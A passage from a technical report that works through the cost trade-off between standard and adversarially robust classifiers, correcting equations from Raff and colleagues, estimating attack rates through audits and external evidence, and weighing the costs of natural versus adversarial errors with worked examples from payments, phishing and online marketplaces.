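Raff and colleagues make a similar calculation with what they call a stylized model. The standard model has accuracy A, and the robust one has accuracy A − z, so z is the clean accuracy lost. They assume that every attack on the standard model succeeds and that every attack on the robust model fails. A failed attack leaves the input no harder than an ordinary one, so the robust model errs at the rate 1 − A + z on both kinds of input. The two models break even when:

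(1 − p) c_n (1 − A) + p c_a = (1 − p) c_n (1 − A + z) + p c_a (1 − A + z)

Collecting the terms gives:

p c_a (A − z) = (1 − p) c_n z

This is the rule from above, with z as the rise in the natural error rate and A − z as the fall in the adversarial error rate. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it simplifies to z = pA. When the standard model is 95% accurate (A = 0.95) and 1% of inputs are attacks (p = 0.01), the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points of natural accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate on natural inputs to be worth using.

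The paper's own general equation, p c_a z + c_n = p (c_a A + c_n z), differs slightly from the correct rearrangement, which has c_n z instead of c_n on the left. With equal costs, the printed equation would reduce to pA = 1, which is impossible for any model that ever makes a natural error. The paper's next step, pA = z, follows from the correct version, so this looks like a typo that did not affect the result.

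The assumption that the robust model stops every attack matters more. None of the networks in the previous section comes close to it. Let s be the share of attacks that the robust model stops. The fall in the adversarial error rate is then s × (A − z), and the largest loss of clean accuracy that still breaks even is:

z = k p s A / (1 − p + k p s)

With equal costs and 1% of inputs attacked, a robust model that stops only half of the attacks can lose 0.48 points of clean accuracy and still break even, instead of 0.95. The table gives the lowest clean accuracy at which a robust model breaks even with the same 95% accurate model at the same attack rate.

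| Cost ratio k | If it stops every attack | If it stops half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.05% | 94.52% |
| 10 | 86.3% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 47.3% | 63.1% |

The robust model in the running example gets 82% of ordinary inputs and 51% of attacked ones right, so it stops about 62% of the attacks that could have changed a correct answer. Its break-even attack rate for k = 1 is 20%. If it stopped all of those attacks, the rate would be 13/95, or under 14%.

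Raff and colleagues' equation implies that robustness brings more benefit when the standard model is more accurate, because an attack can only spoil an answer that would have been right. With an equal cost c for every error, the saving per input is c × (pA − z), which grows as A rises. Yet they argue that the benefit is greatest when the standard model is least accurate, and that the robust version of such a model would then be too poor to be effective. Their advice against robust models for most companies does not need this argument, because it also rests on the rarity of attacks, the loss of accuracy and the price of training.

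### Adding the cost of training

To include the price of training, Raff and colleagues add a term D for the extra cost of making the model robust. The corrected equation is:

(1 − p) c_n (1 − A) + p c_a = D + (1 − A + z) × ((1 − p) c_n + p c_a)

The published equation has a minus sign before the last p c_a, so the robust model's errors on attacked inputs would count as a gain. With equal costs, the corrected equation gives c = D / (pA − z), which matches the paper's result. The robust model is worthwhile only if an error costs more than this. If z is at least pA, no error cost is high enough, even before counting the cost of training.

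Like every other term in the equation, D is a cost per prediction. It is the extra training cost divided by the number of predictions the model makes before the next retraining. Suppose a conventional training run costs $10,000 and the robust one costs a hundred times as much, the low end of the range that Raff and colleagues give. The extra cost is about $1 million, or one cent per prediction over 100 million predictions. If the standard model is 95% accurate, attackers alter 1% of inputs and robustness lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, the robust model pays off only if an error costs more than $2.22. If the model makes only one million predictions, an error has to cost more than $222.

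In the running example, where errors cost $1 and $10, the robust model saves 13 cents per input when 5% of inputs are attacks, so it would recover a $1 million training bill after 7.6 million inputs. At an attack rate of 3%, just above the break-even rate of 2.5%, it saves under 3 cents per input and would need 37 million inputs to recover the same bill. A company that retrains every quarter has to recover the bill within the quarter.

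For small models, the main drawback of robustness is the extra natural errors, because the added training cost hardly matters. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), which introduced ReBAT, timed ordinary adversarial training of a small CIFAR-10 network at 132 seconds per pass over the training images on one graphics card. At that speed, the usual 200 passes take a little over seven hours. ReBAT took 136 seconds per pass.

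### Choosing from a whole frontier

A company can usually choose among more than two models. It can list the models on the frontier from least to most robust and calculate the exchange ratio of each step to the next model. A step lowers the expected cost if its exchange ratio is below the weighted attack odds. If the ratios rise along the list, the model with the lowest expected cost is the one just before the first step that fails this test. On a frontier with many closely spaced models, it is the one where the exchange ratio equals the weighted attack odds.

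For the five CIFAR-10 networks from the *SORA* tests in the previous section, the exchange ratios between successive networks rise from 0.15 to 0.69, 1.15 and 2.6, so each network is the best choice over some range of attack rates.

| Training method | Weighted attack odds | Attack rate if k = 10 | Attack rate if k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | below 0.15 | below 1.5% | below 0.15% |
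| ATAS | 0.15 to 0.69 | 1.5% to 6.4% | 0.15% to 0.68% |
| Two-step adversarial training | 0.69 to 1.15 | 6.4% to 10% | 0.68% to 1.1% |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 1.15 to 2.6 | 10% to 21% | 1.1% to 2.6% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | above 2.6 | above 21% | above 2.6% |

The choice of models to compare can matter as much as the estimate of the attack rate. For k = 10, a company that compares only ordinary training with ten-step adversarial training will find a break-even attack rate of 2.9%, so it will choose the ten-step network if it expects 5% of inputs to be attacks. If a natural error costs $1, that network's errors cost 47 cents per input, compared with 57 cents for ordinary training. ATAS, which the company left out, would cost about 43.5 cents.

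The same rule has long been in use for detectors such as fraud filters, where the two errors are false alarms and missed frauds. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, plot each classifier on an ROC graph, which has the share of frauds caught on the vertical axis and the share of honest cases wrongly flagged on the horizontal one. All classifiers on a straight line with the following slope have the same expected cost:

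slope = (cost of a false alarm × share of honest cases) / (cost of a missed fraud × share of frauds)

If attacked inputs take the place of frauds and ordinary inputs the place of honest cases, this slope is one divided by the weighted attack odds. Their example has five negative cases for each positive one. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5 and the weighted odds are 0.2. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5 and the weighted odds are 5, so a different classifier is best even though no classifier's performance has changed.

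Provost and Fawcett also show that a classifier can be the best for some combination of costs and class shares only if it lies on the *convex hull*, the outer boundary of the points on the graph. Some models on the frontier do not. Suppose a network has a natural error rate of 11% and an adversarial error rate of 80%, which puts it between the ordinary network (7.1% and 100%) and ATAS (12.8% and 62.8%). It is on the frontier because neither of those models beats it on both rates. But moving from ordinary training to this network has an exchange ratio of 0.20, while moving from this network to ATAS has a ratio of 0.10. A company with weighted odds of 0.16 that looked only one step ahead would stop at ordinary training, although going straight to ATAS has a ratio of 0.15 and is worthwhile. The company should remove models that are not on the hull before applying the rule.

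### How far the last step goes

The last gains in robustness along a frontier can add many natural errors. In the results from *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, strengthening the attacker in ReBAT's training added about 24 natural errors for each adversarial error removed at the best checkpoint (the saved version of the network that did best against a test attack), and about 8 at the end of training. These ratios assume equal numbers of ordinary and attacked inputs. For k = 10, the stronger training attacker is worthwhile only if at least 45% of inputs are attacked at the lower ratio, or 70% at the higher. For k = 100, the thresholds are 8% and 19%.

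*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* reports the same comparison from its own training runs. On the small network, the ratio was about 9 at the best checkpoint and 18 at the end of training, so this time the end looked worse. On a larger network, it was 180 at the best checkpoint and 36 at the end. On CIFAR-100, training against the stronger attacker lowered both clean and robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, so no attack rate could justify it.

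The ratios vary so much because these CIFAR-10 runs each gain under 0.4 points of robust accuracy while losing three to five points of clean accuracy. A company can still decide without knowing the exact ratio. If the true gain in the first comparison were one point, far more than either study measured on CIFAR-10, the loss of 4.52 points would still give an exchange ratio of 4.5 and a break-even attack rate of 31% for k = 10.

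Giving up a little robustness for more clean accuracy can be worthwhile. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* also trained ReBAT to partly imitate a second network trained only on unaltered images. At the best checkpoint, clean accuracy rose from 81.86% to 83.59% and robust accuracy fell from 51.13% to 50.70%. The gain was about 4 times the loss, so the change is worthwhile unless the weighted attack odds exceed 4, which for k = 10 means an attack rate of about 29%. This ratio is also uncertain, for the same reason. At the end of training it was 7.5, which favours the change even more.

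Past a certain point, stronger training no longer improves robustness. Another sweep in the same paper raised the training budget partway through ordinary adversarial training and tested every network at 8/255. A later budget of 12/255 gave 78.17% clean accuracy and 50.99% robust accuracy, compared with 73.92% and 50.28% at 14/255, and 69.51% and 49.58% at 16/255. The last two networks are worse than the first on both measures, so they are not on the frontier.

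### Lambda as a risk weight

The training objective in the first section, (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × loss under attack, has the same form as the expected cost. Dividing the expected cost by (1 − p) c_n + p c_a makes its two weights add up to one. The weight on adversarial errors is then:

λ = p c_a / ((1 − p) c_n + p c_a)

λ is an attack rate adjusted for cost, and λ / (1 − λ) is the weighted attack odds. If the two errors cost the same, λ equals the attack rate. With an attack rate of 1%, λ is 0.09 for k = 10 and 0.50 for k = 100. The two models in the running example break even at λ = 0.20 whatever the value of k. The common setting of λ = 1 would suit a company that receives only attacks, or one to which natural errors cost nothing.

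The formula gives at best a starting value for λ, because the two losses don't count errors, as the first section explained. If they did, training with this λ would aim directly for the lowest expected cost. A company can train networks at several values of λ above and below the starting value, measure each network's operating point, and compare their expected costs.

The adjustable network of Wang and colleagues avoids the repeated training runs. They suggest that an autonomous agent could give more priority to robustness in an adverse environment. The agent would move along the frontier as its estimate of p rises. It would need a table of measured error rates for each setting, since the control's λ is a weight on losses and may not match the risk weight.

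### Why beta is not a risk weight

In TRADES, β is the weight on a penalty that stands in for boundary error. Splitting the adversarial error rate into natural and boundary error turns the weighted cost into:

(1 − λ) × natural error + λ × (natural error + boundary error) = natural error + λ × boundary error

In this form, β takes the place of λ, which can never exceed 1. Even if every input were an attack, turning one boundary error into one natural error would gain nothing, because the output is wrong either way. A weight of 6 on actual error rates would mean accepting up to six natural errors to remove one boundary error.

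The limit of 1 depends on assigning the cost c_a to every wrong output on an attacked input. If inputs the model would have got wrong without the attack are instead assigned only c_n, the weight on boundary error becomes p × k, which can be larger than 1. For example, an attack rate of 6% with k = 100 gives a weight of 6. But this choice is hard to defend for the bank, which loses the same money whether or not the fraudster needed to alter the input to get the payment through.

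Researchers do not derive the weight of 6 from an attack rate and costs. *Failure Cases* uses 6 for TRADES and for a related method called MART, following the original papers, and describes no attack rate or cost. It sets the weight on its own penalty to 1. Its main experiments use a budget of 8/255 for every method, so the difference between 6 and 1 reflects the different penalties and not a different threat.

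A toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows what a true weight of 6 on boundary error would do. One classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can change every one of its answers. Another always gives the same answer, so it is wrong half of the time and no attack affects it. With a weight of w on boundary error, the accurate classifier has a weighted error of w and the constant one has 0.5. The constant classifier therefore has the lower weighted error whenever w exceeds 0.5, and a weight of 6 would favour it heavily. Yet in practice, training with β = 6 usually produces useful networks, such as the one with 78.45% clean accuracy in the *SORA* tests, so the training penalty must count for much less than the boundary error it replaces.

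TRADES adds a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the right one a probability of 0.55 on the original image and 0.45 on the altered one. The attack has changed the answer, which is a full boundary error, but the KL divergence is only 0.02. If the network had given the right class 0.45 on the original image, it would have made a natural error, and the ordinary loss would have been 0.20 higher. For this image, β, the weight on the penalty, has to be 10 before the boundary error adds as much to the loss as the natural error would.

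If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 instead, the penalty is 1.76 and the ordinary loss rises by 2.20, so a β of 1.25 is enough to make them match. The right β depends on how confident the network is about each image, so no single value can be right for all of them.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, where they say their weight has to reflect the trade-off between natural and boundary error, the mathematical conversion from loss to error rate, and the gap between the penalty and the boundary error it approximates. Only the trade-off relates to risk. A company that copies β = 6 from a research paper still has to measure the resulting network's operating point and put it into the cost formula. In the *SORA* comparison, the TRADES network had the lowest cost for k = 10 only if more than a fifth of all inputs were attacks.

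## How can the attack rate be estimated?

To choose between two models, a company only needs to know whether its attack rate is above or below the rate at which the two models break even.

### Presence, frequency and rate

People who call an attack "likely" may be talking about any of three quantities. *Attack presence* is whether anyone exists who wants the classifier to fail and is able to alter its inputs. *Attack frequency* is the number of campaigns that such people run in a given period, where a campaign is a batch of altered inputs from one attacker with one aim. The *attack rate*, p, is the share of inputs that attackers have altered. Only p belongs in the cost formula, but most of the available evidence is about presence or frequency. The three are related as follows:

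attack rate = probability that an attacker is present × campaigns per year if so × altered inputs per campaign / total inputs per year

Suppose a bank screens 50 million payments a year. It thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is trying to evade its filter, and that such a person would run 12 campaigns a year with 400 altered payments in each. The estimated attack rate is then 0.5 × 12 × 400 / 50 million, or 0.0048%. At the running example's exchange ratio of 0.255, a robust filter is worth using only if an adversarial error costs more than about 5,300 times as much as a natural one. Even if the bank were certain that the attacker existed, the estimated rate would only double, to 0.0096%.

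Attack campaigns are often short. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) cites research on phishing, which uses fake websites to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The median campaign in that research lasted under 21 hours, and 95% were over within 72 hours. If all 400 altered payments arrive on one day, they make up 0.29% of that day's payments. That is above the break-even rate for k = 100, although the yearly rate is far below it. A bank that installs one filter for the year should use the yearly rate.

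For a carmaker, the number of inputs is much larger. Suppose its cars read 100 million signs a day. Vandals put stickers on ten signs a year, and 100 of its cars pass each one before someone cleans it. The attack rate is then about 0.000003%. The two made-up sign classifiers at the start of this report have an exchange ratio of 0.06, so the robust one is the better choice only if k is above about 2 million.

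The attack rate p is the share of all payments that fraudsters have altered to fool the filter, whether or not the payments get through. It differs from the fraud rate because some thieves try a stolen card without altering anything, and if such a payment goes through, that is a natural error. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and a tenth of those have had the amount or hour changed to get past the filter, p is 0.01%. A bank that sees only the altered payments that got through has to estimate p by dividing their share of all payments by the filter's adversarial error rate.

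### Auditing a random sample

Raff and colleagues recommend that every company audit a random sample of its predictions with careful labelling, whether or not it is worried about attacks. One benefit is an upper limit on p. If attackers have altered a share p of all inputs, a random sample of n inputs contains no altered ones with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

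(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a company audits n inputs and finds no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the attack rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 inputs, it can exclude a rate above 1% at that confidence level, and to exclude a rate above 0.01% it has to audit about 30,000. If it finds one attack, the upper limit is about 4.7/n, and if it finds two, about 6.3/n.

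The table shows how many inputs a company in the running example would have to audit, without finding an attack, to conclude that the standard model is cheaper.

| Cost ratio k | Break-even attack rate | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14 |
| 10 | 2.5% | about 120 |
| 100 | 0.25% | about 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.025% | about 12,000 |

For many companies, a random audit takes a few days' work and costs much less than training a robust model. When a single adversarial error can be disastrous, k is very high and random audits become impractical.

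The 3/n rule assumes that reviewers recognise every attack, but an attack that changes each pixel by at most 8/255 is hard to recognise. The reviewer sees an ordinary photograph that the classifier has mislabelled, just as she would after a natural error. If the natural error rate is 5% and the attack rate is 0.01%, an audit of 30,000 inputs contains about 1,500 natural errors and three attacks. To find the attacks, she has to use information other than the image, such as who submitted it and what else that account sent.

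Attacks can be hard to recognise. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026), by Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, used simulated oil wells to test software that works out why an instrument's readings are off. The software correctly identified 42% of the attacks when the alarm sounded and 73% six hours later. If reviewers recognise only a share s of attacks, the upper limit on the attack rate after n audits without a find becomes 3/(s × n). If they recognise 42%, 300 such audits rule out only rates above 2.4%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 710. Simulated oil wells are a poor guide to payments, but waiting should also help a bank identify attacks, because cardholders often take weeks to dispute a charge.

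Reviewers can also mistake ordinary inputs for attacks. If they do this for one ordinary input in 1,000, an audit of 30,000 inputs will produce about 30 false detections alongside the three real ones, so a second reviewer should check every detection.

The sample also has to cover the whole period. Three hundred payments from one Tuesday reveal nothing about a campaign that ran on Thursday.

### Why alarms are a poor count of attacks

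A company may prefer to install a detector for altered inputs and count its alarms. Suppose the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary inputs, and the attack rate p is 0.01%. In a million inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are correct, so a company that counted every alarm as an attack would overestimate p about a hundredfold. This is the *base-rate problem*. If p were 1%, almost half of the alarms would be correct.

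Subtracting the expected false alarms works on paper:

attack rate = (share of inputs flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives exactly 0.01%. But if the company believes that the false alarm rate is 0.99% when it is really 1%, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.021%. At low attack rates, the estimate depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, which nobody knows that precisely.

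It is better to relabel a random sample of the alarms. Reviewers would expect to find about nine attacks in a sample of 1,000. Multiplying that share by the share of inputs flagged, then dividing by the 90% detection rate, brings the estimate back to about 0.01%. This takes far less work than auditing 30,000 random inputs. The weak point is the detection rate, which comes from tests on known attacks. A separate random sample of unflagged inputs gives an upper limit, again 3/n, on the share of those inputs that are attacks.

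Companies already have queues of suspicious cases, but these are usually not random samples. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a commercial detector that compares web pages with those of well-known brands. It blocks pages when it is highly confident that they are imitations, lets them through when its confidence is low, and sends those in between to human analysts. The number of phishing pages in that queue is little help in estimating how many scored low and went straight to users.

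### Evidence from outside the company

A company can look for attacks on other companies in incident databases such as MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base that collects case studies of attacks on AI systems, and the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database and found no evidence of an incident caused by adversarial examples. That is some evidence that such attacks were rare, but companies have reasons to keep successful attacks quiet, and they can't report the ones they never noticed. The databases also don't record how many inputs nobody attacked, so they can show that attacks happen, but not how often.

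Surveys, such as the one of practitioners in the first section, have similar gaps because they count people or organisations rather than attacks. A bank that has suffered one attack can give the same answer as a bank that suffers a thousand a day. Those who have been attacked may also be more willing to respond.

Threat intelligence (reports on criminal groups, their tools and their targets) is more useful for estimating frequency. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, started from an industry feed that listed 15.7 million phishing addresses over 25 months, about 630,000 a month. This numerator is large, but it includes only what the feed's members reported, and a company still has to work out how many of these pages its own classifier would meet. Commercial providers also see mainly their own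 customers and earn money from concern about threats.

User reports miss the most successful attacks, because recipients don't recognise them. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, analysed ten months of phishing messages that had passed every filter at five companies, but they knew only of the messages that recipients had reported. Draganovic and colleagues showed real phishing pages to 126 people without mentioning phishing, and some pages deceived most of them, including IT experts.

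A honeypot is a decoy system with no real users, so nearly everything sent to it is suspicious and the base-rate problem mostly disappears. A bank could run a decoy payment service and record how people try to get past its filter. It would learn about attackers who probe any system they find, but probably not about those who target that bank specifically. The bank also couldn't use the share of attacks on the decoy to estimate their share among real payments.

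The remaining option is expert judgement. Raff and colleagues rate p for attempts to fool a deployed model as "low" when the attacker can only query it, "medium" when the attacker has some knowledge of it, and about zero when the attacker knows everything about it. They rate the last case lowest because someone with that much access usually has easier ways to do harm. They acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement. If one reader takes "medium" to mean 1% and another 0.01%, their required cost ratios differ by a factor of 100. Asking experts for a range for each term in the conversion formula is better, since they may know a lot about campaigns and nothing about the bank's payment volume.

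### What real attackers have done

Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from MITRE ATLAS. They excluded cases with no other detailed source and cases in which the attackers used no machine learning, so the eight are not a representative sample.

Three of the cases were academic demonstrations: a printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition, a sound that fools a speaker verification system, and a copy of a translation model. Another three were weaknesses that outsiders discovered and disclosed. In one, researchers got an antivirus product to accept malicious files by adding text from its list of trusted files. The other two were a flaw in a spam filter and a leak of a face recognition company's data.

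The last two involved real actions by outsiders. In one, Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, which is not an attempt to make a classifier err. In the other, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a face recognition check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. So only one of the eight was a malicious attack that fooled a deployed classifier, and it relied on impersonation rather than tiny changes to an image.

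There is more evidence on phishing, because attackers produce so much of it. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector had been uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques that had been known for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing, and needed 320 and 608 queries respectively. When the researchers presented the paper, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

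Ji and colleagues looked at 6,000 phishing pages, 1,000 that had got past each of six detectors. For the four detectors that compare logos, between 35% and 76% of the missed pages differed visibly from the genuine ones, for example because the logo was missing, was a different colour or had extra text on it. Not all of these differences were deliberate evasion. For three of the four detectors, 10% to 19% of the misses involved out-of-date logos, which a careless phisher might have copied from an old page.

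The remaining pages had logos that looked much like the real ones, and Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may be making subtle changes on purpose. Their measurements don't establish this. They note that most of these logos scored just below the detector's threshold, but every missed page has to score below it. They also report that the altered logos were close to the originals because most had a signal-to-noise ratio above 4 decibels. But a ratio above 4 is compatible with very large changes, since an image in which no pixel value has moved by more than 8/255 has a ratio of at least 30 decibels.

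In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues altered the logos on the login pages of 110 well-known brands and paired the pages with lookalike web addresses. One detector, Phishpedia, caught 68% of the pages with unaltered logos. Three gradient-based attacks lowered this to between 58% and 61%, recolouring the logo lowered it to 18%, and deleting the logo lowered it to 11%. An attacker who can delete a logo has little reason to compute gradients, although a page without a logo may fool fewer visitors.

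More recent papers mostly repeat the earlier finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, notes that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also finds very few known cases, but argues that a sensible attacker would use such methods against Magika, a classifier that routes files to specialised detectors within a larger malware-scanning system. This argument concerns attackers' incentives rather than observed attacks.

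### What this means for epsilon

Known attackers mostly don't stay within a small perturbation budget. They delete, recolour, add and impersonate. This creates a mismatch in the cost formula, because p would count every altered input, while the adversarial error rate would come from tests with perturbations of at most 8/255.

In the running example, the robust model appears to be the better choice when attackers alter 5% of inputs and k is 10. Suppose that only a tenth of the altered inputs contain small pixel changes, and that robust training gives no protection against the rest. The weighted attack odds for the pixel changes are then 10 × 0.5% / 95%, or about 0.05. That is far below the exchange ratio of 0.255, so the standard model is the better choice. A company should estimate a separate attack rate for each kind of manipulation and multiply each rate by the error rate measured against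 that kind.

For payments, an epsilon limit on the size of a change hardly makes sense. A fraudster might change the amount from $200 to $2,000, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, and no one can say whether the change of device is "small". In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2023), Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso replace epsilon with the money the fraudster has to spend on the change. They assume that he attacks only if his gain exceeds his cost by some margin. If the cheapest change that gets past the filter costs $30, he has no reason to alter a payment worth $20. The bank needs only a lower limit on his costs.

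Allagan and colleagues apply a similar idea to phishing pages. They measure an attacker's effort by time, so that one unit is a change that can be made within a day and four units are a change that takes weeks. The median effort needed to evade detection was two units for all four types of classifier, and over 80% of the edits were to three low-effort features. Removing every low-effort feature that the attacker could change helped, but that is a decision about the inputs, not about ε or λ.

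### Rating feasibility instead of probability

Security engineers often avoid stating a probability of attack. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, instead uses an *attack feasibility* rating, from "very low" to "high". In one permitted method, engineers score the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment the attack needs, and how easily the attacker can get access. They then combine the rating with the severity of the harm to get a risk value.

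A carmaker can rate the feasibility of an attack before it has sold any cars, when there are no attacks to count. Engineers can also check the rating with tests. Putting a sticker on a stop sign takes only a printer and access to a public road, which suggests high feasibility. But published stickers mostly failed in the tests on commercial cars described in the first section, so a reliable attack probably requires inside knowledge of the car's software, which lowers the rating.

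A feasibility rating doesn't measure how often an attack happens, though. Almost anyone with a saw could cut down a stop sign, but few people do. Two attacks with the same rating may differ a thousandfold in frequency, and the carmaker can't put "high" into the cost formula. Ratings are most useful for ruling out attacks. If an attack takes weeks to prepare and campaigns last three days, its share of p is probably close to zero.

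The more basic reason for the standard's approach is that attacks are deliberate. A camera lens gets dirty at a rate that doesn't depend on what the carmaker expects, but an attacker can wait, pick the weakest target and change plans when the defence changes. Attacks also come in batches, so a single new campaign can suddenly multiply p. On this view, the past frequency of attacks is not a property of the system in the way a failure rate is, and a precise p gives false confidence.

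These are good reasons to distrust an extrapolated frequency, but the decision still depends on p. A company that installs the standard model acts as if the weighted attack odds were below the exchange ratio, even if it never estimates p. The probability can describe the company's own uncertainty about what attackers will do, without implying that they act at random. The estimate should then include a range and the conditions under which it holds, such as the current model and access rules.

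One of those conditions is that attackers still have easier options. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security and the accuracy of its models, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in. A low attack rate today may partly reflect how many other weaknesses attackers can still exploit.

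## How do the costs of the two kinds of error compare?

Suppose an online marketplace uses a classifier to check a million photographs of goods a day. Attackers have altered 0.1% of them to get banned items listed. With the two models from the running example, the marketplace can expect these errors each day:

| | Errors on 999,000 ordinary photographs | Errors on 1,000 altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
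| Standard model | 49,950 | 1,000 |
| Robust model | 179,820 | 490 |
| Difference | 129,870 more | 510 fewer |

The robust model adds about 255 natural errors for each adversarial error it removes, so by the break-even rule it is the better choice only if the cost ratio k is above about 255. If a natural error costs $1 and k is 10, the standard model's errors cost $59,950 a day and the robust model's cost $184,720. If k is 1,000, the standard model's errors cost $1,049,950 a day and the robust model's cost $669,820. As with the attack rate, the marketplace only needs to know whether its k is above or below the break-even point.

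### Why an adversarial error can cost more

Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved in error. An ordinary borrower may repay voluntarily, or the lender can go to court, but an attacker may already have arranged to launder the money or move it to a country that won't cooperate. Raff and colleagues therefore suggest that the costs of the two errors may differ by orders of magnitude. For the marketplace, a cost ratio of 100 (k = 100) would still favour the standard model, while a ratio of 1,000 would favour the robust one.

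An attacker can also choose which input to alter. Kireev and colleagues point out that a $2,000 fraudulent payment can be far more profitable than a $200 one. If the frauds a bank misses through natural errors average $200 and attackers concentrate on $2,000 payments, that choice alone makes k about 10.

The attacker may also choose which wrong output to cause, and when. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign will probably still slow down, so an attacker who wants a crash would try to make the car read it as a speed limit sign, perhaps on a wet night. An attacker who gets a banned item listed with an altered photograph can repeat the trick until someone notices, but the attack rate p already counts each repeat as another altered input. Repetition should raise k only if the later errors do more damage than the first, for example because buyers stop trusting the site.

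The standard robustness test can make k look more important than it is, because it counts every wrong output as a success for the attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that defenders against malware may care about only one kind of wrong output, and the same may be true of the bank with its fraud filter. If the altered photograph of a banned knife is classified as a banned gun, the marketplace loses nothing. It should either test with attacks that aim for the harmful output or count these harmless errors as zero when it averages the cost.

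Sometimes the two kinds of error do equal harm, as with the bank's fraudulent payments or a missed tumour, which harms the patient whatever caused the miss. An error can also be very damaging without any sophisticated attack. Raff and colleagues recall the public outcry after Google's image classifier labelled two African Americans as gorillas.

Natural errors can cost more in total than adversarial ones even when each costs far less, because every user is exposed to them every day. If an adversarial error costs the marketplace 100 times as much as a natural one (k = 100), the 129,870 extra natural errors cost as much as 1,299 adversarial ones. Attackers alter only 1,000 photographs a day, so a model with this many natural errors would not be worthwhile even if it stopped every attack.

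### Counting the new errors

The cost of an average natural error can be a poor guide to the cost of the errors a robust model adds. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained robust networks to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Two of the networks had almost the same accuracy, 83.1% and 83.2%, but the first detected 0.8% of the malignant lesions and the second 41.3%. The published figures imply about 170 malignant lesions per 1,000 images. If a false alarm costs one unit and a missed malignant lesion costs ten, the ratio the study used, the first network's errors cost about 1,690 units per 1,000 images and the second's about 1,060.

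To find the new errors, the marketplace has to run both models on the same ordinary inputs. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call an input a *negative flip* if the old model gets it right and the new one gets it wrong. They compared two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each network was right on half of those images and wrong on the other half, switching networks would create new errors on 5.2% of images with no change in accuracy.

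In the running example, the robust model's natural error rate is 13 points higher, but the share of new errors could be anywhere from 13% to 18%. It is 13% if the robust model repeats all the standard model's mistakes, and 18% if it repeats none of them. Suppose the marketplace tests both models on 10,000 ordinary photographs. Both are right on 8,050 and both are wrong on 350. The robust model is wrong on another 1,450 that the standard model gets right, and it corrects 150 of the standard model's errors. The marketplace then sorts these 1,600 photographs by what each error would have led to:

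| Consequence for the marketplace | Cost per error | New errors | Corrected errors | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, since nobody complains | $0 | 1,300 | 130 | $0 |
| Staff have to put the listing right | $5 | 140 | 20 | $600 |
| A good seller leaves the site | $200 | 10 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Total | | 1,450 | 150 | $2,600 |

If the standard model's errors cost $1 each on average, a forecast based on average accuracy would put the cost of the 1,300 added errors at $1,300, half the real figure. The added errors cost $2 each on average, so the robust model is worthwhile only if an adversarial error costs more than about $509, instead of $255.

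Most of the cost comes from ten lost sellers, and a count that small is imprecise. Its 95% range is roughly 5 to 18, which puts this part of the cost between $1,000 and $3,600. The marketplace can narrow the range by testing more photographs of the kind that lead to serious errors, as long as it then corrects for having oversampled them.

That correction weights each error by *exposure*, meaning how often that kind of input occurs in use. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines the acceptance criterion for a safe system in the same way, by adding up the probabilities of the inputs on which the system behaves acceptably. Suppose medicines make up half of the marketplace's test set but only 5% of its listings. Each error on a medicine then counts as 0.1 errors, and each error on anything else as 1.9. If eight of the ten serious errors were on medicines,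 the weighted total would be 4.6, and their cost would fall from $2,000 to $920.

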